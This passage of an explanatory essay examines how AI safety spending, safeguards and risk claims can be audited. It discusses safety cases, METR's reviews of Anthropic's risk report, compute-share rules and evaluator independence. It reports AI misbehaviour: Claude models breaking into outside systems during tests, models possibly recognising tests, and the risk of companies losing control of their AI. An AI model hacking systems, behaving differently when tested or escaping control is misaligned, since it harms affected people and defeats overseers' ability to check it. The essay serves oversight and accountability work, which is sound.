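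The forecasts are also rough. FutureSearch gave the same information on three proposals to Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic. Claude Code estimated that the GPAI Policy Lab had a 28 percent chance of success without the donation, while FutureSearch estimated 11 percent. This 17-point gap is larger than the 16-point gain FutureSearch expected from the entire $2.47 million. FutureSearch reports that its system beats such agents on other questions, but it has a commercial interest in that claim, and the grant forecasts won't resolve until the end of 2028.

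### Questions a judge can settle

FutureSearch's questions can be resolved because they are about public documents and fixed dates, so private use doesn't count. FutureSearch notes in its reasoning on Transluce that many organisations already use the tools privately. The forecast is therefore partly about whether AI companies name their suppliers.

| Question | Can a judge settle it? |
|---|---|
| Will 250 parliamentarians sign by the end of 2028? | Yes, by counting names |
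| If the donor pays, would they have signed without the money? | No |
| Will an AI catastrophe kill most people by 2035? | In practice, only if the answer is no |
| Did the grant lower the chance of such a catastrophe? | No |

A funder could still test whether the forecast gains are right on average by drawing lots among similar proposals, funding the winners and comparing uptake in the two groups. Across FutureSearch's 18 proposals, the average chance of success rises from about 33 to 47 percent with full funding. The funder would need about 140 proposals in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size. The test would measure the effect of the funder's money on uptake, but the funder would still have to guess the effect of uptake on risk.

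### Budgets without a model

Modellers can reply that a budget set without a model depends on the same assumptions but leaves them unstated. FutureSearch observes that donors make forecasts about their grants, whether "deliberate or implicit".

At Jones's value of $10 million per life, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. If the government refuses to spend another $1 billion on AI safety, it is acting as if the money would lower the chance of everyone dying by less than one in 3.4 million. The reduction may be that small, but few officials who refuse the money will have considered the number.

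The government may also have reason to refuse because the same money could do more good elsewhere. GiveWell estimates that its main programmes save a life for roughly $5,000, and at that rate $1 billion would save 200,000 people. To save as many on average, a $1 billion AI safety programme would have to lower the chance of losing all 8 billion people by one in 40,000. A charity choosing between the two should use this test, which is much stricter.

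The modellers are right that refusing to estimate effectiveness doesn't avoid the problem, but that is a better reason to publish assumptions than to adopt the budgets calculated from them. An official who can't defend any estimate of effectiveness can still publish how much her programme would have to reduce risk for its budget to break even, and ask critics whether they think it could.

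## Auditing AI safety budgets and claims

A break-even figure is more useful if someone outside the programme can check the numbers behind it. For AI safety, that can mean three kinds of audit. A spending audit checks that a company spent the money and computing power it reports. A safeguard audit checks that the protections it promised are in place and working. A risk audit checks whether the evidence supports the company's claims about the remaining danger.

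| Audit | Main evidence | Access the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Invoices, payroll, computing logs, the counting rule | Financial and computing records |
| Safeguards | Tests of live systems, monitoring logs | Permission to run unannounced tests wherever the safeguard should work |
| Risk claim | Results for unreleased models, training records, staff interviews | Roughly what an employee can see, and the right to publish |

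A company can pass an audit of its safety budget and fail an audit of its safety claims. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on contractors' chats for 11 months, until April 2026. An accountant checking spending on the filters would have had no reason to notice, but a tester who sent a dangerous request from a contractor's account could have found the gap in an afternoon.

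Risk audits need the most access. METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed a pilot risk report for Anthropic in 2025. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and a draft of the company's internal review, and key employees answered METR's questions in interviews.

### A minimum share for safety

Spending audits would matter more if governments required companies to spend a minimum amount on safety. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes such a rule for computing power. Companies would have to use at least 70 percent of their computing to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. They could also meet the safety minimum by donating computing to outside non-profits.

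Companies would have to publish the results of their safety research and, by default, the code. This is meant to spare regulators from deciding what counts as safety, because a company that used its safety allocation for capability research would pay the full cost of work that also benefited its competitors. Auditors with access to complete records would check that the company had published what it should, and could approve exceptions, such as for code that would reveal a model's design.

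However, a company might keep its best methods out of its safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the experiments less relevant to its real systems. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting the minimum at about 5 percent, a share low enough to do little damage if companies spent all of it on capability. The government would adjust the publication rules until they worked and then raise the minimum.

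Even a 5 percent minimum might require a real change. Anthropic's reported 6 percent was a share of research computing, but the proposed minimum is a share of all computing. If research uses half of a company's computing, 6 percent of research computing is 3 percent of the total.

The proposal still measures inputs, so a company could meet the minimum with honest but useless safety research. Because the research would be published, outside researchers could at least notice that it was useless.

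### Checking the share

To verify the share of computing used for safety, an auditor needs to know both the total and the safety portion. The total is much easier to measure. Gan cites research suggesting that outsiders can detect and measure computing power, and that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one.

Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, which can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The company's logs account for 7 million of those hours, and it labels 350,000 of them, or 5 percent, as safety. If the missing 200,000 hours were secret capability research, the true safety share would be 4.9 percent, so the gap in the logs hardly matters here.

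The auditor then picks 200 of the safety-labelled hours at random and checks what the chips were doing. If 30 of them were plainly capability work, about 15 percent of all the safety-labelled hours are mislabelled, and the safety share falls to about 4.3 percent. With a sample of that size, the true share probably lies between 4.0 and 4.5 percent.

A larger sample would narrow that range, but two auditors who read all the logs could still disagree about the share because they might differ on how to count dual-purpose work, such as teaching a model to find mistakes in its own code.

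The company also knows far more than the auditor about what an experiment is for. AI Futures Project suggests interviewing whistleblowers, and mentions technical tools such as zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Such tools could prove which program ran on a chip, but not that it was run for safety research.

AI Futures Project proposes audits as a serious alternative to publication. Auditors would confirm that the work is safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability findings in its main models. That estimate would again depend on judgement.

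### Safety cases

A risk audit is easier when the company sets out its reasoning. The company can do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to edit its website. In its safety case, the company argues that the agent can't reach customer records, that a monitor checks every edit, and that staff can undo any edit within an hour. An auditor can test each of these claims. If the company later lets the agent handle refunds, it needs a new safety case, because undoing an edit doesn't recover money already refunded.

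Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has much the same structure. Its section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, makes eight numbered claims and lists limitations. One claim is that the models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that shows up everywhere and that Anthropic hasn't noticed. Four supporting claims are weaker, with conclusions of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". They draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training the new models received, and tests of those models.

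Four moderately good reasons can together make a strong case, but only if they are fairly independent. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, the tests of the new models would be less reassuring, and so might the experience with earlier models that went through similar tests. An auditor should look for shared weaknesses like this before accepting a judgement of "very unlikely".

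AI Futures Project proposes that governments eventually use safety cases to enforce a limit on risk. Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk, and regulators would average the estimates. In its example, the limit is a 1 percent chance per month of a company permanently losing control of its AI. If three companies operated at that limit for 18 months, there would be about a 42 percent chance that at least one of them permanently lost control. By comparison, the American aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

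The aviation limit is also far easier to check, because engineers can test parts and study many years of flights. Assessors of AI companies would have to defend a figure of 1 percent against a company that wanted 0.5 percent, with no record of past catastrophes to check either figure against. AI Futures Project acknowledges that companies would pressure the assessors, and that a hostile government could use their subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked.

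### METR tests Anthropic's claims

METR's reviews of the August report show what an outside auditor can do. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the misalignment argument using only the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. METR changed some wording after Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the review as questioning the report's methodology while affirming that the risk was low. These findings are compatible, since a weak argument can have a true conclusion, and an auditor should report on both the argument and its conclusion.

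METR had much more evidence for its November work on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It studied internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

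According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the evidence included Anthropic's benchmark scores, which had risen since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent range 1.5 to 2.8). METR cautioned that the acceleration might apply only to well-specified, easily graded tasks, or that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress.

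Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised a company report on the same question within weeks.

The main weakness of the exercise is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes McCandlish's reply, in which he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and increase the danger by helping other companies go faster.

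That is a reasonable argument for secrecy, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. This is an improvement, because METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, thinks it isn't enough. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "auditing" such claims, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. An accountant can work in private because other accountants would apply the same rules. Risk assessors have no such rules yet, and they can hardly develop them without seeing one another's evidence.

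### Who audits, and who pays

Outside audits of American AI companies were still mostly voluntary in December 2026. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits, but only from 2028. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI systems, and its AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with the state. Mowshowitz describes a draft federal bill, which Anthropic shared with Congress, that would override significant parts of state law.

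In the White House accord of September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* names the signatories as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the accord is voluntary and that companies keep considerable control over what outsiders examine and publish.

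Anthropic has gone furthest in practice. In October it gave six METR employees office space, company laptops and about the same access as its own risk assessors have. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. Their work is separate from METR's November assessment, which began earlier.

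| Arrangement | What outsiders examine | Who pays | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Largely up to the company | No settled system | Largely up to the company |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | METR's donors | Its findings, except for narrowly defined redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | Anthropic | Less than METR |

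These arrangements mostly concern safeguards and risk claims rather than budgets. METR could probably use its access to audit spending too, and Anthropic plans to have embedded evaluators monitor measures such as its safety share. The evaluators will also examine incidents, which are the closest thing to an outcome in their review.

OpenAI is further behind. Its chief executive has supported giving evaluators access similar to employees', and by December the company had announced that it would allow what Mowshowitz called "at least some form of embedded evaluators".

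Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The planned spending is another input measure, and it doesn't show how freely Accenture will criticise a company that pays it. The two companies also run a joint business group. In an open letter described by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

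METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that this access is worth a great deal of money and that METR isn't really independent. Gyges adds that METR has only about 35 employees and that Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

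The November findings count against the strongest version of this criticism, since METR published them shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing and they included a complaint about the company's public report. But the objection about authority still holds, because Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR, while a bank can't dismiss its government examiners.

### A one-page report to a funder

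Suppose a foundation pays an AI company to make its agents safer and asks for a one-page report each year. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Entry | Reported | An auditor can confirm | An auditor can't confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $4 million on safety alone, or $9 million with work that also improves the product | Both totals | Which total is the right one |
| Outputs | 3 published studies, and a monitor on every agent | That the studies exist and the monitor is running | That the studies made anyone safer |
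| Safeguard test | Monitor blocked 540 of 600 planted harmful actions | The result, by planting more | That real harmful actions are as easy to spot |
| Incidents | 2 in 20 million tasks, with 54 other harmful actions blocked | The number of tasks and the known cases | That there were no others |
| Yearly risk of a $500 million breach | 2% without the programme (range 0.2% to 6%), and half that with it | The arithmetic and the sources | The probabilities |

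The auditor can also compare entries. The monitor caught 90 percent of the planted actions. If it catches real ones equally often, the 54 blocked actions imply about 60 attempts, so about six should have got through. The company found only two. Chance could explain some of the difference, but the auditor should ask how hard the company looked for more.

She should also check the denominator of any incident rate. After Claude models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts with internet access, including one with a fourth incident. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. That is reassuring about the search, but dividing four by 481 million would make the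 danger look far too small. Many of those transcripts came from tests that had nothing to do with hacking, so the useful denominator is the number of tests in which a model could have reached the internet.

The foundation will care most about the last row. The central estimate is that the programme saves an average of $5 million a year, slightly more than the $4 million spent on safety alone. The range runs from $500,000 to $15 million. The auditor can't determine which figure is right, but she can report whether the company left out evidence that would have widened the range.

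The auditor should sign off each row separately. If she gives the whole page a single approval, readers may trust the risk estimate because the invoices were in order.
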